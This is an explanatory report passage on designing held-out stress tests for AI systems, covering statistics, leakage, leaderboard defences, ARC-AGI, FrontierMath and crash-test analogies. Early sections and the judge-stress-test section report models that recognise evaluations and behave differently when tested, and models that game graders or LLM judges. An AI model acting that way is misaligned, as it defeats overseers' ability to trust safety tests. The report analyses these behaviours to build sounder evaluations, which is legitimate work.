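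Training that rewards cheating may make a model's behaviour depend more on who is judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared two models with versions that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and found that the cheating versions responded more strongly to changes in their beliefs about the grader. If this holds more widely, reliable safety testing may be hardest for the models that most need it.

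*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. As a precaution in their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any version that showed more signs of recognising an audit than the original model did. That check relied on what the model wrote, so it would not catch recognition that the model didn't put into words.

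One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool, built on Petri, that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Another is to change the model's internal activity so that it treats the test as ordinary use. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then applied this method, and the model behaved during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can use this method only if they have access to the model's internal workings, which most companies do not give to the public.

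## How to design a held-out stress test

Even a realistic stress test can mislead. In the warehouse example, the score of the model that classifies photographs of parcels as damaged or undamaged may fall by chance or because the task became impossible. It may also hold steady because the model ignores the photographs. Evaluators can rule out most of these explanations if they plan for them before the first run.

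### Stating the expected behaviour

The design starts with what D'Amour and colleagues call a *contract*, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove wrong. An example is "If the camera moves by up to 20 centimetres, the model still classifies at least 85% of parcels correctly." "The model copes with camera movement" is too vague because it doesn't say how far the camera moves or how accurate the model must remain.

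Some contracts require the model's answer to stay the same, for example when the courier's logo changes, and others require it to change, for example when the box is torn. The evaluator also has to know which answer is right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures whether further training changes how a language model responds to harmful requests or to being shut down. Its author kept a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the desired answer. The rule is sensible, but he applied it alone, and a second reviewer might have disagreed with some of his choices.

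### Choosing stressors and their severity

Stressors should come from how people will use the system. The warehouse can check maintenance records for knocked cameras and failed lamps, ask staff what goes wrong, and list planned changes such as a new type of packaging. The test should also include changes to the settings that operators are likely to adjust.

Those settings can change what a test finds. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a small model that reasons before it answers was trained further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time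 and money, so a test run only with reasoning on, the default, would have missed a change that users could encounter. The study covers two small models, only one of which can reason before answering.

*Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* compares learning methods on naturally occurring stress tests and reports that choices in test design can lead to different conclusions. Evaluators should therefore write down the rule for including cases before they see any scores.

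The engineer should also set the severity in advance, because someone who sets it afterwards can produce almost any drop in performance. If most knocks in the warehouse's records moved the camera by less than 5 centimetres and the worst moved it by 20, the engineer could test at 5, 10, 20 and 40 centimetres. The 20-centimetre result shows whether the system meets the contract, and the 40-centimetre result shows how much margin is left. Testing at several levels also shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

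### Three forms of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three forms, which suit different contracts.

A *stratified* test splits an existing test set into groups and compares the scores. The warehouse might compare brown, white and black parcels. This needs no new photographs, but it can only find problems in groups that the test set already contains, and small groups give imprecise results. If the system classifies 45 of 50 black parcels correctly, its score of 90% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 4 percentage points.

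A *shifted* test measures the average score on a different mix of cases. Evaluators can alter existing cases, for example by adding noise to pictures, or collect new ones with another instrument or from another population. D'Amour and colleagues used another population to test *polygenic risk scores*, which predict a characteristic from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so a model can use any one of them with little effect on its score on the standard test. The researchers trained 1,000 models of eye pressure that used different variants on mostly British people, then tested them on people classed as non-British. The models' scores varied far more in the non-British group, and their rank correlation with the British test scores was only 0.135.

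A *contrastive* test compares a model's answers on the same case before and after one change. The engineer photographs each parcel from both camera positions and counts how often the answer differs. This links a failure to a specific change, whereas a shifted test may change several things at once. If the answer should stay the same, the engineer can count these failures without knowing which parcels are damaged. But a model that is wrong in the same way both times will pass, so the test needs some labelled cases too.

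### Controls

A drop in score is informative only if the task can still be done. The simplest check is to have people do it under the same stressor. If warehouse staff classify 97% of the original photographs correctly but only 80% of those from the new position, the moved camera probably hides some of the damage. A model that falls to 78% is then close to the best score possible on those photographs. For programs, a reference solution can serve the same purpose, as in SpecBench.

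A stress test that rewords or reformats text needs a check that the meaning hasn't changed. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) used two automatic checks of meaning before accepting an altered text. People who reviewed 100 samples of each type agreed that 87% were equivalent to the originals. The other 13% could by themselves account for a small drop in scores.

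A steady score also needs a control. The engineer can cover the parcel in each photograph with a grey rectangle, and accuracy should then fall to chance. If accuracy stays high, the model is using something else in the picture, much as some robot models kept working when the instruction was blank.

The evaluator should also find out how much scores vary when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A *null test* compares a system with itself, so any difference is noise. For the warehouse, a good null test would take the camera down and put it back in the same place, because this also captures small changes in lighting and mounting.

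The opposite control is a change that the test ought to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* used increasing shares of harmful advice for this purpose. An engineer could weaken a copy of the parcel model, perhaps by training it on pictures from a single angle. If the copy scores about the same as the original on the stress test, a pass is little evidence that the original is robust.

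To judge a training method rather than one finished model, a tester needs several copies trained with different random seeds, as in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. A buyer usually has only the finished model and can skip this step, but should repeat the stress test when the supplier retrains the model.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks under standard conditions and 85% under a stressor, with 200 different tasks in each condition. The standard error of the difference is

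√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The 5-point drop is only about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. With 350 tasks per condition, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the drop is two standard errors.

Even 350 tasks may be too few. A real 5-point drop would exceed the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, because the measured drop will vary around the true one. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size requires about 680 tasks per condition, by the sample-size formula recommended in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

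Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces this number, because a hard task tends to be hard in both. For example, the engineer could photograph the same 200 parcels from both camera positions.

| Invented results for 200 parcels | Correct after the move | Wrong after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the move | 166 | 14 |
| Wrong before the move | 4 | 16 |

The scores are again 90% and 85%, but only the 18 parcels whose result changed contribute to the uncertainty in any important way. The standard error of the difference is now

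√((0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / 200) = 0.021

where 0.07 and 0.02 are the shares of parcels that changed in each direction. The drop is 2.4 standard errors, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 275 parcels instead of 680 in each condition. If success before the move told the engineer nothing about success after it, pairing would bring no gain.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of language models. Testing both models on the same questions, rather than separate ones, typically halved the variance, so half as many questions gave the same precision. Wang also distinguished the noise caused by the choice of questions from the noise caused by a model answering the same question differently each time. The second was usually larger, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. On a set of 164 programming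 problems, two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if they were tested on separate questions. Using the same questions reduced this to 8 points, and averaging reduced it further to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs cannot replace new tasks. In an example from Miller, questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering each four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

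Treating related cases as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the tests of self-interest and of accepting shutdown each had 30 questions, with six wordings of each question, and the analysis counted each question as one unit. If all six wordings always got the same result, 180 answers would hold no more information than 30, and the naive standard error, which treats every answer as independent, would be too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

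Even when no drop appears, an evaluator can't rule out a real one. If the 200 paired parcels had shown no average difference, with the same standard error of 2.1 points, the data would still have been compatible with a true drop of up to about 4 points. A report of "no significant loss" should state the largest drop compatible with the data.

### Choosing a metric

The retention ratio can favour the worse system, as these two invented ones show.

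| System | Standard score | Score under stress | Drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 0.95 |
| D | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 0.90 |

System C has the smaller drop and the better ratio, but system D scores far higher in both conditions. A buyer should choose D if 72% is good enough for the job, and neither system if it is not. The ratio still helps measure how sensitive a system is to a stressor, so evaluators should report it next to both scores.

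Some studies cap the ratio at 1, as Rabanser and colleagues did for software agents. The cap stops a lucky result from looking like extra robustness, but it also biases averages downwards. A system with no real loss might score 0.97 in one test and 1.03 in another. Its average is 1.00 without the cap and 0.985 with it.

Averaging across stressors can hide a serious weakness, as it can in the robustness score for medical AI. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an overall score would have missed the effect of the harmful advice because the effect was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. An average is suitable when a company expects to encounter the stressors about as often as they appear in the test, but the worst result matters more if one failure could injure someone.

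The lowest score across several stressors tends to understate the system's true score under that stressor. Suppose a system's true score is 85% under each of ten stressors, and the evaluator runs 200 separate tasks for each. The lowest of the ten measured scores will average about 81% by chance. Rerunning the apparent worst case on new tasks gives a fairer estimate.

A stress test should count rare but severe failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score because an agent that causes a disaster in 1% of tasks would still have a high average. A small test can easily miss such failures. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without one, so 300 clean runs only make rates above 1% unlikely.

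Stressors also occur together, and the robot experiments suggest that their combined effect can be worse than their separate effects imply. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Seven stressors at five strengths each give 35 single conditions, 525 pairs and nearly 280,000 combinations in all. The warehouse could start with combinations that have a common cause, such as a power fault that dims the lights and blurs the pictures, and add a random sample of the rest.

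### Stress tests for the scorer

The scores themselves can also be unreliable, because a language model can learn to get higher scores from a *judge*, another model that rates its answers, without giving better answers. Akter and colleagues developed the Evaluator Stress Test to detect this. It changes features that should not affect the score and checks whether the score changes.

The test makes five versions of an answer with a different format, for instance with paragraphs turned into bullet points, and five with different wording but the same format. It then compares the average loss of score from each kind of change:

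G = format loss / (format loss + content loss)

A value of G above about 0.6 suggests that the answer's score comes mainly from its format. In one of the paper's examples, format changes lowered a clear summary's score by 0.08 and content changes lowered it by 0.15, so G was 0.35. People rated the summary almost as highly as the judge did.

The formula can give a G outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. In the paper's example of a gamed answer, the format loss is 0.31 and the content loss is −0.12, because the score rose when the content changed, so G is about 1.6. G also ignores the size of the effect. An answer that lost 0.03 from format changes and 0.01 from content changes would have a G of 0.75, even though format hardly affected its score. The content changes are also mostly paraphrases, so a good answer could have a low content loss simply because it was still good when reworded.

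Akter and colleagues combined the test with two other detectors and compared the results with human judgements of 1,200 cases. According to the abstract, 74.2% of the flagged cases were real gaming and the method found 78.6% of all gaming, but these figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full method. At these lower rates, if 170 of 1,000 answers were gamed, the method would catch about 128, miss 42 and wrongly flag 50. That is accurate enough for selecting answers for a person to check, but not for acting on the flags without review.

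The researchers also tried three kinds of change, such as reordering sentences, that they had not used to calibrate the method. A combined measure of its accuracy fell only from 0.734 to 0.709, which is some evidence that the method was not tuned to particular changes. But used alone, the Evaluator Stress Test caught only 12% to 18% of answers that relied on confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations, because these survive a change of format. Adding the other detectors, one of which tracks whether the judge still agrees with people, raised the rate to 71% to 75%.

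### Maximising a proxy on purpose

A developer can also test a proxy by pushing it much further than usual and measuring whether the target changes with it. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) does this with a proxy for *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The proxy uses the model's *attention*, the weights that control how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. If attention changes when the examples have the wrong labels, a researcher might conclude that the model is learning from the examples.

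He and Hu trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 5,000 steps and rewarded it for making this change in attention larger. The proxy rose from 0.516 to 1.413, just short of its maximum of √2, or about 1.414. They measured the target as the model's accuracy with correct examples minus its accuracy with mislabelled ones. This difference stayed close to zero and ended at −1 point. The model had raised the proxy in an easy way, by focusing on different parts of the text in the two cases, whether or not those parts were useful. The share of cases in which its strongest attention fell on a label dropped from 58% to 26%.

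The experiment shows that this proxy can reach its maximum without a gain on one reasonable measure of the target, but not that maximising it ruined in-context learning. Three comparison models trained without the extra reward also had gaps close to zero, between 0.5 and 3.5 points, so there was little for the training to reduce. On an easier test with arbitrary labels, the model with the maximised proxy had the largest gap of the four, at 35 points against 19 to 30 for the others.

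The evidence of harm to general ability is stronger. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 37.1% early in training to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The test had only 240 questions, so the drop is about 2.2 standard errors by the formula for separate sets of tasks. He and Hu used one base model and mostly single training runs, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

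The method is still useful because it can reveal a bad proxy before a developer relies on it. It requires at least one measure of the target that is not used in training, and preferably several, since the two measures of in-context learning gave such different results. A proxy that fails the test may still be safe to use for monitoring. He and Hu argue that attention measures remain informative for models not trained to score well on them.

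### Stressors that nobody thought of

No finite set of stressors can cover all the conditions a system might meet. In a theoretical analysis, D'Amour and colleagues compared simple networks that differ only in their random starting values and have the same standard error rate. For any one of these networks, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects the others. The harmful shift depends on random choices made in training, so an evaluator who drew up a list of stressors beforehand would be unlikely to include it. The shift is a worst case chosen with full knowledge of the network, and ordinary use may never produce it.

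Random sampling allows a limited claim about untested stressors. Suppose the warehouse has records of several hundred disturbances, and the engineer picks ten at random and recreates them. If the model passes all ten, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would fail under no more than about 26% of the disturbances on record. Photographing more parcels under the same ten would not improve that figure, because the sample size is the number of disturbances. To lower the figure to 5%, the model would have to pass all of about 59 randomly chosen disturbances. Neither result would apply to a kind of disturbance that has never been recorded.

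## How a stress test stays unseen, and what happens when it does not

Evaluators can slow leakage by hiding a stress test, changing it or limiting what each result reveals. None of these methods prevents every leak, and secrecy makes errors in the test harder to find.

### Routes of leakage

The most direct way for a model to see a stress test in advance is through its training data. Developers collect text and code from across the web, which may include published test items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from paraphrased or closely similar ones and lists several checks. Someone with access to the training data can search it for long passages that match test items. An evaluator can also put a *canary string*, a unique random sequence of characters, in each test item and later see whether the model can complete it. A model that completes the string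 has almost certainly seen the item, though this check can miss training on a paraphrase or on a copy without the string. Cases written after the model's training data ended avoid this problem.

Training a model on items similar to those in a test leaves no copied text to find. The ARC-AGI tests, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, were meant to be impossible to prepare for. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a rule, different for every task, which the test-taker must work out and apply to a new grid. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, explains how a developer could prepare anyway. The developer has a model generate and solve tasks in the same style, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most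 of the kinds of rule that the hidden tasks use.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that training data similar to the hidden tasks is now helping models on the first two versions of ARC, though they cannot tell whether developers intended this. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had therefore very probably seen ARC data. However, anyone may train on the public tasks, and knowing the colours does not solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure raised scores.

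Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it, by keeping design changes that raise its published score, as they now can with LIBERO-Plus. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle solver whose designers tuned it on 120 public tasks. It scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on hidden tasks, which the paper presents as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points if the tasks are independent, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 14 points. The solver also scored 94.5% on hidden tasks from the first version of ARC-AGI, which its designers had not used. That was a blind test of their design, but the language models inside the solver may have been trained on similar tasks.

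### The best of many equal models

Choosing a model by its score inflates the winner's score even if no test item has leaked. Suppose a developer scores 100 models on the same 500 items, and each model has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of one score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value on average. The winner will appear to score about 84.5%, although it is no better than the other 99.

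| Equally good models compared | Average inflation of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points |

Real candidates tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation. If the errors in any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation for 100 models halves to about 2.2 points. When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real.

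The simplest correction is to score the winner once on items that were not used to choose it. ARC Prize (2025) did this in a competition that drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The live leaderboard used one hidden set of tasks, and after the contest closed, the organisers scored the final entries once on a second hidden set.

### Limiting what each submission reveals

Repeated submissions can cause more inflation, because entrants can use each score to guide their next entry. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated an attack on the kind of leaderboard used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits random answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and keeps the entries that happen to score above 50%. For each question, the final entry gives the answer that most of the kept entries gave. Each kept entry is right slightly more often than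 chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a standard approximation, 1,000 random entries on 4,000 questions would produce a final entry that scores about 61% on those questions but still only 50% on any others.

An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation with 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept only variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training set and the held-out set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

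Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*. The analyst can see the training set but must ask an algorithm about the held-out set. For each model, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
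4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, a model that scored 82% on the training set and 81% on the held-out set would usually get the answer 82%. A model that scored 90% and 80% would get an answer close to 80%, and this would use up one unit. In the simulation, this method prevented the false result. When the researchers added 20 useful variables, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

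The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true accuracy until the budget runs out, however the analyst uses earlier answers. This holds if the held-out cases are independent draws from one source and there are enough of them. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use. Their simulation used 10,000 cases and less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover its good result.

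Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler because a competition needs an accurate figure only for the best entry so far. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. It scores the new entry on the hidden answers.
2. It checks whether the score beats the participant's best published score by more than a fixed step, such as 1 point.
3. If so, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. If not, it shows the previous best score again.

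Suppose the best published score is 80%. A participant whose new entry scores 80.6% sees 80% again and cannot tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. An entry that scores 81.4% appears as 81%.

With *k* entries and *n* hidden answers, the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 entries multiplies √*k* by ten, but raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 11% when there are 4,000 hidden answers. The guarantee weakens if participants use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

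Ordinary participants may do much less damage than an attacker. Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder already. This may also help explain why years of reuse did so little damage to the ranking of ImageNet models.

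Both methods give reliable estimates for further cases from the same source, such as more photographs from the warehouse's moved camera, but neither can make a stressor unseen again once it has been used. Even one low score can lead a developer to train on photographs from many camera positions, and the moved camera is then no longer a held-out stressor. Limiting feedback also doesn't help when test items are already in the training data.

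### Private, fresh, rotating and random tests

Other methods change the test itself or who can see it.

| Method | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private cases | Memorising answers | Training on similar cases |
| Freshly generated cases | Memorising answers, including leaked ones | Training on other cases from the same generator |
| Rotation to new versions | Tuning a system to one test over several years | Preparing for the current version |
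| Random choice of stressor | Preparing for only one announced stressor | Preparing for the whole list |

Tasks are hard to keep completely private when testing a commercial model, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers, where the model runs. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, under agreements that the companies will not retain the tasks, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition, so the strongest commercial models are not tested on the best-protected tasks.

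Fresh cases are more useful if they differ from the published ones in more than their details. For the third version of its benchmark, ARC Prize replaced the grid puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It published 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and made the hidden games work differently from the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 200 lines of code and a single 200-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar.

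Evaluators have to replace tests quickly enough to keep pace with developers. ARC Prize releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year. When the third version appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% under one of two test conditions, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Replacing a test also interrupts the record of progress, unless evaluators test some of the same systems on both the old and new versions.

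The evaluator can publish the list of possible stressors but randomly draw the ones to use only after the developer has finished the system, much as a safety tester might choose at random which side of a car's roof to press. Suppose the list has 40 stressors and the evaluator draws five. A developer who prepared for ten of the 40 has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of having prepared for all five. Preparing for 30 raises the chance to 22%, so the developer has a reason to prepare broadly.

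### What the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores can show

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0% in May 2025, when the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) appeared, and 92.5% in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, developers may have trained them on many similar puzzles, or both. Either change would raise scores on the hidden tasks.

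A large gap between public and hidden scores can reveal that a system has memorised public tasks, but it is not conclusive evidence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports drops of 10–20% from public to private sets, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers give both scores. Part of the drop may come from differences in difficulty, since ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says that the public evaluation tasks in the benchmark's first version seemed easier than the private ones.

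ARC Prize used tests with more than 400 people to match the difficulty of the ARC-AGI-2 sets, and expects scores on them to differ by less than 1 point without overfitting. But training on similar puzzles would raise both scores and leave the gap small. ARC Prize accepts an outside entry only if the gap is small, but it also treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have leaked.

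A change of format gives better evidence. The table compares scores on the second and third versions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The first three models do well on the grid puzzles but score very low on the games. Their puzzle scores may come partly from practice on similar puzzles, and the games may need additional skills, such as exploring without instructions. The scoring is also strict, so a model with some real ability can still score very low. It squares a player's efficiency, so a model that completes a level with twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for it, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

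The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence of general improvement, because the hidden games differ from the public ones. With OpenAI's features for managing long tasks, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Without them, carrying forward only its own notes, it scored 62.7%. However, Astra came out about five months after the format became public, so its developers could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

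Preparation by hand can raise scores on particular games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build *harnesses*, software that wraps around a model and guides its play, for three public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains do not carry over to unseen games. Since neither game was among the three it names as targets, its own example suggests that the gains carry over to some unseen games and not others.

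Changing the training data would give more direct evidence. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like tasks and one without, much as researchers removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data. If the first copy did much better on ARC but no better on other unfamiliar problems, most of its advantage would be due to targeted preparation. An outside evaluator could instead change the colour codes or the layout of the grids while keeping the rules, and check that people find the new puzzles no harder. A large drop in the model's score would suggest that it depends on the familiar format.

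Testing a model released before a new format would also rule out preparation for it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games, but two of the models tested were released after the games. The researchers hid the games' names, though a model might still recognise a game from its appearance.

### Errors in a secret test

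Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

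In the hardest group, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a solver who got everything right would have scored 62%. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not directly comparable.

Secrecy was probably only part of the cause. The problems can take a specialist hours or days, so few people could have checked them even if they had been public. Still, outsiders can see only 12 of the 338 remaining problems, while OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. Separate scores for the part OpenAI cannot see would make comparisons with other companies' models fairer.

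An evaluator can reduce these drawbacks without publishing the live test. ARC-AGI-3 required at least two people to solve each game independently, which guards against impossible tasks. Outside experts can check hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics, but the panel reviews the foundation's methods, not every result. Evaluators can also publish retired items so that outsiders can check past scores, although developers can then train on those items. Banks have similarly complained about secrecy in the Federal Reserve's stress tests, whose results can affect how much capital they must hold.

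## Whether held-out stress tests should be required

Car safety raters, emissions regulators and bank supervisors have all had to decide how much to reveal about a test beforehand. Their experience is the best available guide to what requiring held-out stress tests for AI systems could achieve, although AI systems differ from cars and banks in important ways.

### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, introduced its small-overlap crash test in 2012. In the test, a car traveling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side. This imitates hitting a tree or a pole, where the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had by then changed the structure of 97 vehicles,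 and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top rating, "good".

IIHS then moved the barrier to the passenger's side and tested seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. Nobody had rated cars this way before, so this was close to a held-out stress test, though some makers may have run such crash tests themselves.

| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Front structure looked the same on both sides |
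|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. The differences between sides for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between crashes. Inspecting the cars would have missed some of the problem, since the Forester looked symmetrical but still did much worse on the passenger's side. Its maker had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

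IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in an older, easier test, in which the barrier meets 40% of the front, and both did well. Makers sell many models worldwide, and countries where people drive on the left run the older test on what is the passenger's side in the US. So the RAV4 protected both occupants in the older test, which testers normally run on both sides, but only the driver in the newer one, which they normally ran on one side. Two cars are a small sample, and the difference in difficulty may also matter, but we would expect this pattern if makers build for the tests they know about.

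The one-sided repairs may not have been cynical. Because cars often carry only a driver, IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. In Mays's *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, an IIHS spokesman calls this a short-term "Band-Aid approach" for cars designed before the test existed.

Carmakers responded once they expected a rating. IIHS announced in 2016 that it might rate the passenger's side, and it later required an acceptable or good result for its top award for 2018. In the first group it rated, ten of 13 midsize cars were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal, as IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports. None had a seriously weak structure, and the main remaining fault was airbags that let the passenger's head slip past. These cars were newer than the SUVs and were different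 models, so the comparison overstates how much any one model improved. By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested was good on both sides.

Better ratings are also associated with fewer deaths. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes a study of frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, in which drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the car's type and weight and the driver's characteristics. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones. Other differences between the cars, such as newer safety equipment, may explain part of these reductions.

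The crash records also do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal ones. IIHS had earlier estimated that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test. If they caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference in other frontal crashes, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would require a 48% reduction in deaths from small-overlap crashes. A reduction that large is possible, but the cars may also differ in other ways. The study left out the passenger-side test because the passenger seat is often empty. It therefore supports the announced driver-side test but does not directly measure how many lives the surprise passenger-side test saved.

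According to Mays, IIHS randomly chooses which side of the roof to press in its roof-strength test. A carmaker can know everything else about the test, and the cheapest way to prepare is to strengthen both sides. If a carmaker strengthened only one side on each of three models, and the weak side always failed, the chance of all three passing would be 1 in 8.

### Emissions on the road

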